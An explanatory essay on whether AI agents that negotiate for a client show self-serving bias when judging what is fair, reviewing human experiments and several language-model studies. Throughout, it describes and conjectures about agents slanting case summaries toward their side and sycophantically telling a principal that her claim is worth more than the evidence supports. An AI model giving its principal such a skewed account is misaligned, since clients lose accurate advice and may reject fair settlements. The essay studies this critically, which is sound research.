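# Self-serving bias in the fairness judgements of AI agents that negotiate for someone

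## What self-serving bias in fairness means, and how it was found in people

Self-serving bias in fairness is the tendency to judge what is fair in a way that favours one's own side, even when the facts are the same. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly through questions about pay and through mock lawsuits, and many consider it one reason why people with the same information fail to settle. AI agents now negotiate for people too, and whether they show the same bias is an open question.

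Suppose a motorcyclist injured in a road accident is suing a car driver for $100,000, and each of them hands the case to an AI agent. Both agents run on the same language model (a system that produces text in reply to a prompt) and read the same file of testimony and police reports. Their instructions differ only in one line, which names either the motorcyclist or the driver as the client. Somebody then asks each agent separately what settlement would be fair. The motorcyclist's agent answers $45,000, and the driver's agent answers $28,000.

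The motorcyclist and the driver are the principals, the people for whom the agents act. A principal can also be an organisation, such as the driver's insurer. Each agent is a representing agent, an AI agent instructed to act for one party in a negotiation or dispute. The two figures are fairness judgements, statements of what outcome would be fair, and are distinct from what the agents put forward in the negotiation. If the motorcyclist's agent opens the bargaining at $90,000, that doesn't reveal what it would call fair. A high opening demand is advocacy, which means arguing for a side because that is the task, whatever one judges to be fair.

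The $17,000 between the two answers is the role gap, the difference between the fair outcomes that the two sides' representatives name on identical case materials. As a formula:

role gap = fair amount named for the claimant's side − fair amount named for the other side

A positive gap means that each side's figure favours its own principal more than the other side's figure does. The gap doesn't show where the neutral answer lies. If an agent with no side would have said $28,000, the driver's agent has no bias and the motorcyclist's agent accounts for the whole $17,000 gap.

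A gap also does not establish a bias in the full sense. *Self‐serving biases*, a laboratory study of people in the roles of employer and employee, defines the bias as a subconscious change in how people perceive what is fair or right. That definition excludes someone who knows what is fair and names a more favourable number anyway. Experimenters cannot watch the subconscious change happen, in a student or in a model, but they can find a gap and then rule out more ordinary explanations for it. The experiments on people are worth describing at length because they show how much work this takes.

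### The other self-serving bias

Self-serving bias in fairness affects judgements about what two parties ought to get, and it shows up when people on different sides reach different answers from the same facts. The term more commonly refers to the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances, as when a manager attributes a good year to her own judgement and a bad one to the market. That bias concerns the causes of past events and needs only one person.

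The shared name causes confusion. The economist Gallice uses it for overestimating one's own merits, reading information favourably, making biased judgements of fairness and inflating claims. These may well have a common cause in people, but a test for one doesn't test for the others. A model that never blames the market for a bad year might still judge $45,000 fair when it negotiates for one client and $28,000 fair when it negotiates for the other. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 biases. The self-serving bias on their list appears to be the one about credit and blame, which would mean they didn't test for the fairness kind.

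### Pay for seven hours and for ten

Messick and Sentis published a demonstration of self-serving bias in fairness judgements in 1979. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) gives its design and numbers. Participants decided how much someone should get for working ten hours at a task when another person had received $25 for working seven. Some participants heard that they had worked the ten hours, and others heard that they had worked the seven.

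People named $35.24 on average when the ten hours were their own and $30.29 when the hours were someone else's. The $4.95 difference is the bias, because the question changed only in who would receive the money.

Twenty-five dollars for seven hours is about $3.57 an hour, so equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, while equal total pay would give $25. People who judged their own ten hours chose, on average, an amount within 50 cents of the hourly rule, while those who judged someone else's averaged $30.29, close to the $30.36 midpoint between the two rules. (The averages don't show whether each person chose an amount near the midpoint or some people followed one rule and some the other.) Both rules are defensible, so people could favour themselves just by finding the convenient rule a bit more persuasive. This is presumably why the bias is stronger in ambiguous cases, and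 a lawsuit is far more ambiguous than a question about hours.

The pay study has an obvious weakness, though, because participants lost nothing by exaggerating. Someone who wrote $35 may have thought $35 was fair, or may simply have asked for more.

### The motorcycle case

Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock came to study self-serving bias through an old puzzle in the economics of law, which they took up in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993). The longer a lawsuit lasts, the less money the two sides have between them, so both should want to settle. The paper cites an estimate that 95 percent of civil disputes do settle, and the researchers wanted to know why the rest don't.

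A well-known answer at the time was honest error. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes a 1984 model by Priest and Klein in which each side estimates the true value of the case with an independent error that averages zero. Some plaintiff-defendant pairs happen to err in opposite directions and end up in court. But the model makes the testable prediction that, over many pairs, plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates will be equal on average.

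To test for this bias, the researchers recruited undergraduates and law students at two universities and randomly assigned each to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute based on a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 over a traffic accident. Both students in a pair received a short summary and the same 27 pages of material from the original case. Because the roles were random, the plaintiffs were no more inclined beforehand to sympathise with motorcyclists than the defendants were, so any average difference between the two groups came from the role.

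The students also learned that a judge in Texas had read the same materials and chosen an award between $0 and $100,000. They did not know the amount, which was $30,560. Before bargaining, each student wrote down a guess at the judge's award and the amount they considered fair for the plaintiff to receive in a settlement.

The students had been in their roles only as long as it takes to read a case file. Even so, the plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair averaged $17,709 higher. The first gap is nearly half of what the judge actually awarded, and the second is well over half. If the students' errors had averaged zero, they would not have produced these gaps.

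### Why the researchers paid for accuracy

The students may not have believed the figures they gave. A student with the plaintiff's role might have written down a high figure to influence the other side, or because being hopeful carried no penalty. The group used the same file again in 1995, and accounts of that experiment show how its design dealt with both possibilities.

Each student knew beforehand that the other side would never see their answers, so giving a high number could not help them bargain. Landeo points out that with disclosure, a plaintiff would have had a reason to inflate the fair figure to draw out a better offer. The researchers paid students an extra dollar if their guess fell within $5,000 of the judge's award. In this experiment, $10,000 of settlement was also worth a dollar, according to the lecture notes of the economist David Autor (Autor (2006), in *Bargaining,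 Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Exaggerating therefore gained a student nothing and put the bonus at risk. Two students whose guesses were $14,527 apart could not both earn the bonus, because the winning range was only $10,000 wide. A student who noticed that their role was biasing their guess would have corrected for it to earn the dollar.

The bonus covered only the prediction, because there was no judge's ruling on what is fair to check the fairness judgement against. The claim that people sincerely hold their biased views of fairness therefore rests on an inference. The same people gave both answers in the same sitting, and their predictions favoured their own side even though they could earn money for accuracy, so it is reasonable to think that their fairness judgements, which leaned the same way, were sincere too. That seems right for most of the fairness gap. However, the fairness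 gap is $3,182 wider than the prediction gap, and the extra amount could reflect either a real difference between what people find fair and what they expect from a court, or exaggeration that nothing discouraged.

By Autor's account, the fairness question in the 1995 version asked for a fair settlement from the vantage point of a neutral third party. That wording slightly reduces the risk that participants simply played their role, since it explicitly invited them to step out of it. Even so, Babcock and colleagues grant that participants in any such experiment may take cues about how they should behave. A student who hears "you are the plaintiff" may think that the researchers want a plaintiff's answers. The payment for accuracy gave participants a reason not to answer that way when making the prediction, but they had no comparable incentive when judging fairness.

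### From the gap to the failed settlement

The size of the gap also predicted which pairs would fail. In 1993 the pairs whose predictions of the award lay far apart were much more likely to end in impasse, that is, without an agreement. Babcock and colleagues later ran the same case with 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards a course grade, and their figures give a sense of scale. In the 39 pairs that settled, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $6,562 on average. In the 10 that did not, the difference was $41,800. (These figures pool ordinary pairs with pairs who had first listed the weaknesses of their own case.)

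Bargaining theory partly explains why a gap between the two sides' expectations can stop a deal. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of *P*, the defendant expects an award of *D*, and each side still has to pay *C* in legal fees if it holds out. The plaintiff gains from any settlement above *P* − *C*, and the defendant gains from any settlement below *D* + *C*. Some settlement therefore benefits both as long as *P* − *D* is smaller than 2*C*. If both sides are optimistic enough, the difference reaches 2*C* and no settlement benefits both.

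But that explanation is incomplete. Under the 1995 rules, each side lost $5,000 in fees after every five-minute round without a settlement, and a pair that never settled lost $25,000 each, so 2*C* is $50,000 at the outset. A gap of $14,527 leaves more than $35,000 of room to settle, and even the failed MBA pairs' gap of $41,800 is below $50,000. The room shrinks as fees are spent, and by the last round any gap is enough to close it, but two people who cared only about money would have settled long before then. Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that the students seemed to care more about getting what they regarded as a fair settlement than about maximising their expected earnings. If that is correct, people turn down money because an offer strikes them as unfair, and what they consider unfair depends on which side they are on.

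This part of the evidence doesn't establish that the gap between the two sides' judgements causes impasse, because the researchers randomly assigned the roles but not the size of the gap. A stubborn person might both read the file hopefully and bargain hard, in which case the gap would predict impasse without causing it. The 1995 experiment was designed to address this problem by varying when people learned their role. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from the whole series that the bias does cause impasse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had already found the same bias in a bargaining game where failure to settle led to a costly strike.

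### From litigants to agents

All of this evidence is about people, and the students were much closer to principals than to representatives, because they played the parties themselves and what they kept depended on the settlement. Professional negotiators are a better comparison for an AI agent. Babcock and colleagues cautiously suggest that seasoned negotiators of teachers' contracts and experienced trial attorneys "may suffer" from the bias as well.

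The usual explanation of the bias in people makes it even harder to extend the result to AI agents. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. Psychologists call the general process motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want. The students had such a reason because they stood to gain a few dollars or part of a grade. An agent that reads the accident file for the motorcyclist earns nothing from a high settlement, and it is unclear what a one-dollar bonus for accuracy would mean to it. Agents may still be biased without a payoff, but the human experiments do not establish that they are.

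One view is that AI agents do favour the side they represent when they judge what is fair. Developers train language models on a great deal of human writing, much of it by people arguing their own side, and a model may have learned to read a case from its assigned side even though it has no stake in the result. If so, agents in opposing roles should still judge fairness differently when the question is private, asks for a neutral answer and has no bearing on the negotiation.

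Sceptics would attribute the $17,000 difference to obedience or noise. An agent instructed to act for the motorcyclist may treat every question as part of the job, including the one about fairness, and answer as an advocate because the instructions seem to require it. Or the two figures may differ because a model's answers vary from run to run, in which case the difference should average out over many runs, as it should have for Priest and Klein's litigants. Obedience is harder to rule out. Privacy and payment did much to rule it out for the students, and an experiment on models needs some substitute for the payment.

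Others would accept that the gap exists but deny that anything is wrong, because a representative, like a lawyer, is supposed to be partial. This is a claim about what agents ought to do, so it is compatible with either account of what the gap consists of. It is most convincing when applied to what the agent tells the opponent, and much less so when applied to what it tells its own principal. If a motorcyclist asks her agent whether an offer of $32,000 is fair and is told that it falls well short, she may turn it down and then receive $30,560 from the judge, minus her fees.

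## The case that agents come to judge as their principal would

The students in the motorcycle case had money at stake, which an AI agent does not. People who think agents will take sides anyway reply that the money may not have mattered much. Advocates who gain nothing from winning also come to favour the side they argue for, and an agent that prepares someone's case does much of what those advocates did. There is good evidence of this effect in people, but little evidence that it changes what a language model considers a fair outcome, and nearly all of that evidence concerns something other than fairness.

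### Advocates with nothing to gain

In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) tried to remove every reason for favouring a side. They gave 149 students in Bonn the file of a case in which an employee, Hans, was accused of stealing from his company's safe at 7:14 one evening. A technician was "at least 95%" certain that he had seen Hans hurrying out of the accounts office, but a manager had met Hans at 8 o'clock at a school 45 to 50 minutes away. Half the students, picked at random, acted as interns for the prosecution and the rest for the defence. Each spent 20 minutes outlining a pleading.

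The students' job ended when they finished the pleading. They then predicted how a panel of real judges had decided on the same evidence. A correct prediction earned €5, and nothing else they did affected their pay. Of the students who were interns for the prosecution, 64 percent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of those for the defence. Three of the four judges had favoured conviction, so students who predicted an acquittal did not earn the €5.

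Engel and Glöckner then raised the bonus to €100, payable in one case out of ten, and repeated the experiment with 92 new students. The gap stayed about the same, at 56 against 40 percent. These students also said how they would have decided the case themselves, and 54 percent of the prosecution's interns chose guilty, against 31 percent of the defence's. This question comes closer to a fairness judgement than any other in these experiments on advocates, because it concerns what should happen to Hans rather than what a court will do.

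The statistical evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. If roles made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 4 percent of the time in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second. Counting gaps in either direction roughly doubles those figures, so neither result is significant at the usual 5 percent level. But the two experiments agree with each other and with studies that had larger samples.

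A third, very small experiment comes nearest to the position of an agent whose user wants honest advice. Engel and Glöckner told 29 interns that a plea bargain was possible and that predicting the verdict correctly would help the side they represented. The predictions still differed by role (46 against 37 percent for conviction), though with so few people that difference means little on its own. The interns' settlement offers differed far more: on a scale from 0 to 100 daily fines, the prosecution's minimum averaged 70 and the defence's maximum 18. But the bargaining rule set the settlement midway between the two offers, which gave each side some reason to misstate its real limit.

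Advocates also lean toward their own side on questions of law. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court insider-trading case. They worked in groups of three, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendant, and one playing a justice. Most had read about 1,200 words on the case and argued it for ten minutes. Afterwards, half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20 percent of the defendant's lawyers and 40 percent of the justices. Spamann points out that 70 percent of the students could have had no bias and the gap would still be 30 points, so the gap doesn't mean that every advocate shifts a little.

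In two of the six semesters, half of the students first saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". Among students who learned their role in class, the gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. Only 51 advocates saw the reminder, so a fairly large benefit could have gone undetected. Still, an instruction to be neutral is the most obvious thing to add to an AI agent's prompt, and it had little detectable benefit here.

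Working longer on a case doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students competing in mock appeals at four American law schools, who had typically spent more than 30 hours on their case. The students overwhelmingly thought that the legal merits favoured the side they had been randomly assigned.

### Debaters and hired experts

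*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested 473 debaters, who argue both sides for sport, at four international competitions where organisers assign sides at random and teams have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, the debaters estimated how likely certain statements were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

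The two sides' factual estimates differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. These estimates had shown no gap before the debaters knew their sides. The debaters also estimated how the same motion would fare in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result, and the two sides differed by 6 points. Both gaps were about as large after the debaters had listened to the opposition for an hour, and offering a €50 prize for accuracy instead of €5 had no clear effect.

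These debaters had a stake, because they badly wanted to win. They are better evidence that skill and practice don't remove the bias than of how advocates without a stake judge, although the more experienced debaters showed less bias on the factual questions. The effect was also small, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies by Schwardmann and colleagues' calculation. They note that a replication of the 1995 motorcycle experiment found about half the original effect.

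One of their results is a reason to doubt that this extends to fairness. The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion, a choice that depends more on values than on facts. Across the four tournaments, the two sides' choices before the debate did not clearly differ. They did differ at the two tournaments held in person, and the researchers suspect that the online debaters rushed the question. Even so, fairness judgements depend on both facts and values, and the evidence that representing a side changes people's values is weaker than the evidence that it changes their factual beliefs.

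Forensic experts are a harder test of neutrality, because their job requires it. Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders for risk, and led some to believe that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution had. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports that the prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores and the defence's lower ones, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), reviewing this work in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, observe that the shift was clearer on the less standardised of the two scoring tools. This is relevant to negotiation because there is no scoring manual for judging what settlement would be fair.

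Outside the laboratory, some of the partiality comes from people choosing their side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases, in which 18 would work only for the defence and none would work only for the prosecution. An AI agent ordinarily works for whoever runs it, so the experiments that assign roles at random are a better human comparison than working lawyers, who have some choice of clients.

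### A lean that needs no motive

The interns in Bonn kept favouring their side after their job had ended, when doing so could only lose them money. Motivated reasoning does not easily explain this, and Engel and Glöckner had designed their study to look for another explanation. Before the students knew anything about a trial, they rated the clues it would use, set in harmless stories. In one, a bystander was 95 percent sure of having seen a particular man bring flowers for a colleague, and the students rated how strongly this suggested that he had. After the pleading, they rated the clues again as evidence about Hans, on a scale from −500 to 500.

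The prosecution's interns marked down the clues pointing to innocence by 125 points on average and barely changed the others. The defence's interns marked down the clues pointing to guilt by 55 points and the others by 16. Once the analysis accounts for this reweighing, the role has no reliable effect on the predictions. Which pages of the file people reread also affected their predictions, but didn't explain the difference between the roles.

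Engel and Glöckner explain the reweighing with a network model. Each clue and each possible conclusion is a node, and connected nodes strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on the most coherent story. Clues that don't fit that story lose weight in the process. Drafting a pleading favours one story from the start, and the reweighed clues then reinforce it.

Such a network contains no preference for the prosecution to win. This is the best argument for expecting the bias in machines, because it answers the objection that an agent without interests has nothing to bias it. It doesn't show that language models work this way, since the network is a theory of human judgement and may have nothing in common with a language model except the word "network".

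In both of the larger experiments, the interns who took longest over their predictions showed no reliable gap. Perhaps thinking longer corrected the bias, in which case an agent that reasons at length before it answers might correct it too. Or perhaps people with less bias found the question harder and so took longer. Engel and Glöckner measured the time but didn't vary it, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

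### How the shift could get into a model

A model might learn this bias from advocates' writing in its training data, because it is trained to predict how such text continues. In a letter written for an injured motorcyclist, a sentence that begins "a fair settlement would be" usually ends with a high number. A model could learn to finish the sentence that way whenever its prompt names the motorcyclist as the client.

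This is conjecture, because the experiments on models described below did not vary the training text and so can't show what effect it had. One objection is that a model that copied advocates' public writing would learn to argue rather than to judge. But lawyers seldom publish what they privately think a case is worth, so a model may have little else to copy when someone asks the motorcyclist's agent for its honest view.

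The prompt could also lead an agent to judge as its principal would, through role conditioning, which means changing a model's output by telling it which role it holds. Suppose the motorcyclist's agent reads the 27 pages of the accident file, writes itself a page of notes and answers later questions from the notes. If the notes keep the witnesses who help the motorcyclist and drop some who help the driver, an honest assessment of the notes will give too high a figure, even if the agent follows an instruction to be neutral at that last step.

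There is evidence for part of this case. The Swiss summaries described below indicate that role prompts modestly change what a model selects from a legal document. Role prompts can also affect the substance of a model's answers, not just their style. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), which tested models that are now old, found that telling a model to answer as a physically disabled person lowered its scores on reasoning tests by 33 percent on average, compared with answering as an able-bodied person. But lower scores are not evidence that a model's errors would favour a client, and the idea that selective notes lead to a skewed fairness judgement remains conjecture.

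Training could also directly reward an agent for leaning toward its principal's view. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Models tend to go along with what their users believe or prefer, a widely documented habit called sycophancy. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) note in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* that researchers often attribute sycophancy to this kind of training.

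That could plausibly lead an agent to tell the motorcyclist her claim is worth more than it is, but this is still conjecture. If the bias came only from telling clients what they want to hear, it should be strongest when the client asks and fade when a neutral third party does. The agent's judgement would then match the client's hopes only while it was talking with the client.

A developer might instead train a negotiating agent on the money it wins. Whether that would bias the agent's judgement depends on whether believing in its case helps it win, and the evidence from humans is mixed. In Schwardmann and colleagues' study, adjudicators gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side. But in the mock appeals, Eigen and Listokin found that writing instructors judged their overconfident students to be poorer advocates. The idea that training for success would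 favour agents that believe their own arguments is therefore, for now, also conjecture.

### Swiss judgments, summarised for one side

Cho and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how a partisan role affects a model's handling of a case. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half civil. Both models are well behind the current generation. Each model summarised every decision four times, once with no role, once as the judge and once as the attorney for each side, which produced 1,600 summaries in total. The attorney roles were prosecutor and defence attorney in the criminal cases, and plaintiff's attorney and respondent's attorney in the civil cases.

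To find out what each summary had kept, the researchers used other models as readers. One reader listed the facts in the original decision and the steps of the court's reasoning. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 then labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one chosen party (the defendant in criminal cases, the plaintiff in civil ones), and the readers checked whether the summary included it. The measure of partisanship is a subtraction:

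lean = share of favourable items included − share of unfavourable items included

Summaries written for an attorney generally left out more facts than those written for a judge or without a role. They weren't necessarily shorter. The defence summaries by o1 averaged 670 words, twice the length of its summaries without a role, but used a smaller share of those words for facts. The amount of the court's reasoning that summaries included varied between models with no consistent pattern.

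What matters for a representing agent is whether opposing lawyers' summaries lean in opposite directions. Subtracting one lawyer's lean from the other's gives the nearest thing in these data to a role gap, here in percentage points:

| Lawyers compared | Items | Labelled by GPT-4o | Labelled by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney minus prosecutor | Facts | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Defence attorney minus prosecutor | Court's reasoning | 6.8 | 6.9 |
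| Plaintiff's attorney minus respondent's | Facts | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Plaintiff's attorney minus respondent's | Court's reasoning | 0.6 | −2.4 |

Seven of the eight differences have the expected sign, but the two large ones come from the criminal cases, where the two sides had different instructions. The prosecutor's prompt asked for both incriminating and exculpatory facts, because Swiss law requires prosecutors to consider both, while the defence attorney's prompt asked for arguments supporting the client. The two civil attorneys had matching instructions and differed only in the client, like the two agents in the motorcycle example. In the civil cases, the gaps are 2.5 points or less and one has the opposite sign. The underlying scores also varied by roughly 2 to 6 points depending on the models used, which is as much as these gaps or more.

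In the criminal cases, the summaries written without a role favoured the defendant by nearly 5 points on the facts, more than those written for the defence attorney did. Cho and colleagues suggest that an untailored summary may tend to favour the party who is seeking relief or fighting a charge. Whatever the reason, a model with no assigned side is not necessarily a neutral baseline.

The pattern was much stronger in human judgements than in the counts of included facts. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten of the cases. They judged that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, and that fewer than 20 percent of its prosecution summaries did. The contrast may come from tone and framing, which the counts do not measure.

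However, the annotators agreed with one another only modestly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on which side a summary favoured was 0.47 for criminal cases and 0.28 for civil ones. Their agreement on how completely a summary covered the facts was 0.61 on a similar scale, but that figure comes from only ten cases, so its plausible range runs from below zero to 0.90.

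Even if this result were perfectly reliable, it would not be evidence of a biased fairness judgement. The attorney prompts explicitly instructed the models to give the arguments that supported the client and rebut the likely counterarguments, so a model that followed them would produce a partisan summary regardless of how it judged the case. The researchers describe the pattern as motivated reasoning, but they never asked the models who should have won or what result would have been fair. The models also had the court's decision, so there was no open question to judge.

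The study does show that the selective notes in the second half of the motorcyclist's story are a realistic worry. Cho and colleagues warn that small biases in a summary can grow when an agent uses it for later steps. Yet evidence on people suggests that notes can favour one side without the verdict doing so. Otzipka and Volbert had 159 psychologists and psychology students assess a child's statement in an abuse case for the defence, for the lawyers on the victim's side or for the court. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those on the victim's side did, but their ratings of its credibility did not differ significantly.

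### Personas

A persona is a character that the prompt tells the model to be, such as a supporter of a political party. Dash and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. If models do weigh evidence to suit an assigned identity, that is closer to judging fairness than summarising is, because judging fairness requires weighing evidence. However, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found no human-like motivated reasoning, even in models with assigned demographic identities.

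A political persona also implies opinions on the disputed question, and a model that plays the part well will express them. A prompt that names the motorcyclist as the client contains no opinion about what her injuries are worth. If her agent still names a higher fair figure than the driver's agent does, it must have reached that figure from the file and from the fact of working for her. Neither the summaries nor the personas test whether agents do this.

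## The case that the tilt is obedience or noise

Sceptics attribute the difference between $45,000 and $28,000 to obedience or noise. They think the two agents don't disagree about what is fair, and that both would give about the same figure if told to drop their roles and answer sincerely.

A sum makes the claim more precise:

role gap = difference in judgement + difference in advocacy + noise

Sceptics believe that an agent's judgement of what is fair doesn't depend on which side it represents. Averaging over many runs should reduce the noise, and asking the agent for its sincere view should remove the advocacy. The relevant experiments all used language models, so there is no need to extrapolate from people to machines, but hardly any of them involved an agent acting for a client.

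### Nothing to protect

A practising lawyer has a fee and a reputation to protect, and a client who hopes for good news. A language model doesn't benefit from a settlement, and its reputation doesn't suffer if its side does badly. If people misjudge fairness because they want a particular answer, a model with no stake in the answer has no reason to do the same.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, develops a philosophical version of this argument. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion, so that nobody could tailor the rules to their own advantage. Critics reply that people can't forget who they are. Neuman argues that a model doesn't have to, because it has no inherited wealth, citizenship or childhood, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. A model combines descriptions of a great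 many identities rather than removing them as Rawls did, and Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere".

Neuman presents the idea as a research programme and does not conclude that models are neutral. The text that models learn from comes disproportionately from literate, affluent people and from English-language sources. Later training may also reward answers that acknowledge everyone and recommend compromise, so a model can sound impartial without weighing anything. If both agents in the motorcycle case answered $36,500, halfway between their two figures, the role gap would disappear, but possibly only because they had learned that compromise sounds fair.

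The argument also applies best to a model without lasting goals. Neuman expects that an agent with persistent memory, a position in an organisation and long-term objectives could become an interested party. An agent that negotiates for a client partly fits this description, since it has the client's objective for as long as the negotiation lasts. Even for a simple chatbot, the lack of a stake removes only one possible cause of bias. The interns in Bonn favoured their side although they had nothing to gain from it.

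### Prompts that move people

If models have no motives, they should not respond as people do to cues that trigger motivated reasoning. Researchers tested this by repeating, with models, four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people. In one, participants read about a 2007 energy law and, in most versions, which parties supported it. Some were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and they moved closer to their party's position. Telling others that they would have to justify their opinion made no difference.

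*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* tests whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same among ten models given the same materials. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest value for any model was 0.53, and only three of the 22 usable comparisons were significantly positive. The researchers base their conclusion that models lack human-like motivated reasoning mainly on these comparisons.

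Another 18 comparisons were unusable because too many of the models' answers were missing, and they were not missing at random. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt contained the reminder about party affiliation, the condition that matters most here.

A low match with people also doesn't show that a model judged neutrally, because a model that shifted consistently in its own pattern would score low too. A careful, unmotivated judge would rate strong arguments above weak ones, and most of the models did not do so reliably.

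The bigger difficulty is that the models had no party to defend, so the reminder had no allegiance to affect. A representing agent's prompt gives it a side. In one of the four experiments, the researchers gave some models demographic profiles, but a profile doesn't instruct a model to act for somebody.

### Giving the model a share

Another way to test for bias is to tell the model that it will receive a share of the goods it divides. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models for the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods among people who assign them different point values. The ten problems came from a study of people by Herreiner and Puppe. One division might give three people 47, 48 and 43 points, which is nearly equal, while another might give them 47, 93 and 20, which has a higher total but leaves one person with little.

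Each model answered each problem 100 times. In problems I2 and I6, it divided the goods as a bystander. Hosseini and Khanna then told it that it was one of the three people, replacing I6 with a near-copy called I9. The table gives the points that person received in the model's most common answer, first when the model was a bystander and then when it was in that person's place.

| Problem and person | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
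|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2, second person | 48 → 48 | 48 → 48 | 93 → 93 | 93 → 48 |
| I2, third person | 43 → 52 | 43 → 23 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 25 |
| I6/I9, second person | 60 → 20 | 60 → 40 | 20 → 20 | 40 → 40 |
| I6/I9, third person | 52 → 54 | 52 → 54 | 97 → 97 | 52 → 97 |

The model's own share rose in five of the sixteen comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in seven. The two-point gains probably reflect slightly different values in I9. Gemini gained 45 points in one role and gave up 45 in another. GPT-4o gained nine points as the third person in I2 but gave up 40 as the second person in I6.

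Taking part made Llama more consistent about a lopsided division in I6, whether or not it benefited. As a bystander, its most common division, chosen in 69 of 100 answers, gave the third person 97 points. When Llama was the third person, 98 of 100 answers gave it 97 points. When it was the second person, 98 of 100 answers gave it only 20. Looking only at its answers as the third person could therefore mislead, because they make Llama look selfish.

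These results count against a general tendency to self-favour, at least in four models from 2024. But people showed no significant shift on this task either, so the results don't show that the models lack a bias that people have. The problems state every value in points, so they may not be ambiguous enough to produce a shift. The most common answer can also be a poor summary of a model's answers, since in one of GPT-4o's cases it accounted for only 20 of 100 runs.

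### Credit, blame and the middle of the scale

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) did find a small tilt among 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, that played a foraging game in pairs. In each of 60 rounds, both partners chose a location from 1 to 9, where higher numbers offered larger rewards but a greater risk of a predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each agent then stated how much of the credit for a win, or blame for a loss, it deserved compared with its partner.

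The agents were asked for a "truthful opinion" that their partner would not see, so the prompt did not call for advocacy. On a scale from 0 to 1, they claimed an average of 0.031 more credit than blame, compared with 0.081 for 764 people who had played the same game. This is self-serving bias about credit and blame, so it is only indirect evidence about fairness judgements.

The agents chose the middle of the scale's five options in 74 percent of rounds and never chose the top one, which the averages do not show. The prompt labelled the middle option "equally both of us", an easy answer to give about a joint decision. It also included a table of each agent's own earlier answers, so an agent that had answered 0.5 many times may simply have continued the pattern.

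The small average is hard to interpret because 74 percent of the answers were the middle. If the agents chose the middle equally often after wins and losses, the entire difference came from the other 26 percent of answers, and the average difference among those would be about 0.12. A question that offers an obvious even split can therefore make a bias look smaller than it is.

When both partners had chosen the same location, the agents claimed half the credit and accepted half the blame. Most of the bias came from partners who had made the riskier choice. They claimed 0.66 of the credit on average and accepted 0.57 of the blame. Sceptics could attribute even this to obedience, because Okada and colleagues had given half the agents a persona that sees risk-taking as worthwhile. An agent that credits a win to its own boldness may just be following that persona.

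### Noise that repetition doesn't remove

Running a prompt 100 times averages out random variation, but not a model's sensitivity to the prompt's layout. Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the order of the people or the goods in the prompt, which leaves the problem unchanged. Claude gave its most common answer to I2 in 77 of 100 runs, but the frequency of that answer fell by 73 percentage points when the people were listed in a different order. The frequency of Llama's most common answer to I6 fell by 64 points when both orders changed. GPT-4o was steadier, with changes of 2 to 23 points.

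Noise is therefore a more serious explanation for models than it was for Priest and Klein's litigants, whose errors could not be expected to lean the same way. Part of the $17,000 gap could come from something as trivial as which party the prompt mentions first, and running the same two prompts a thousand times would reproduce that part.

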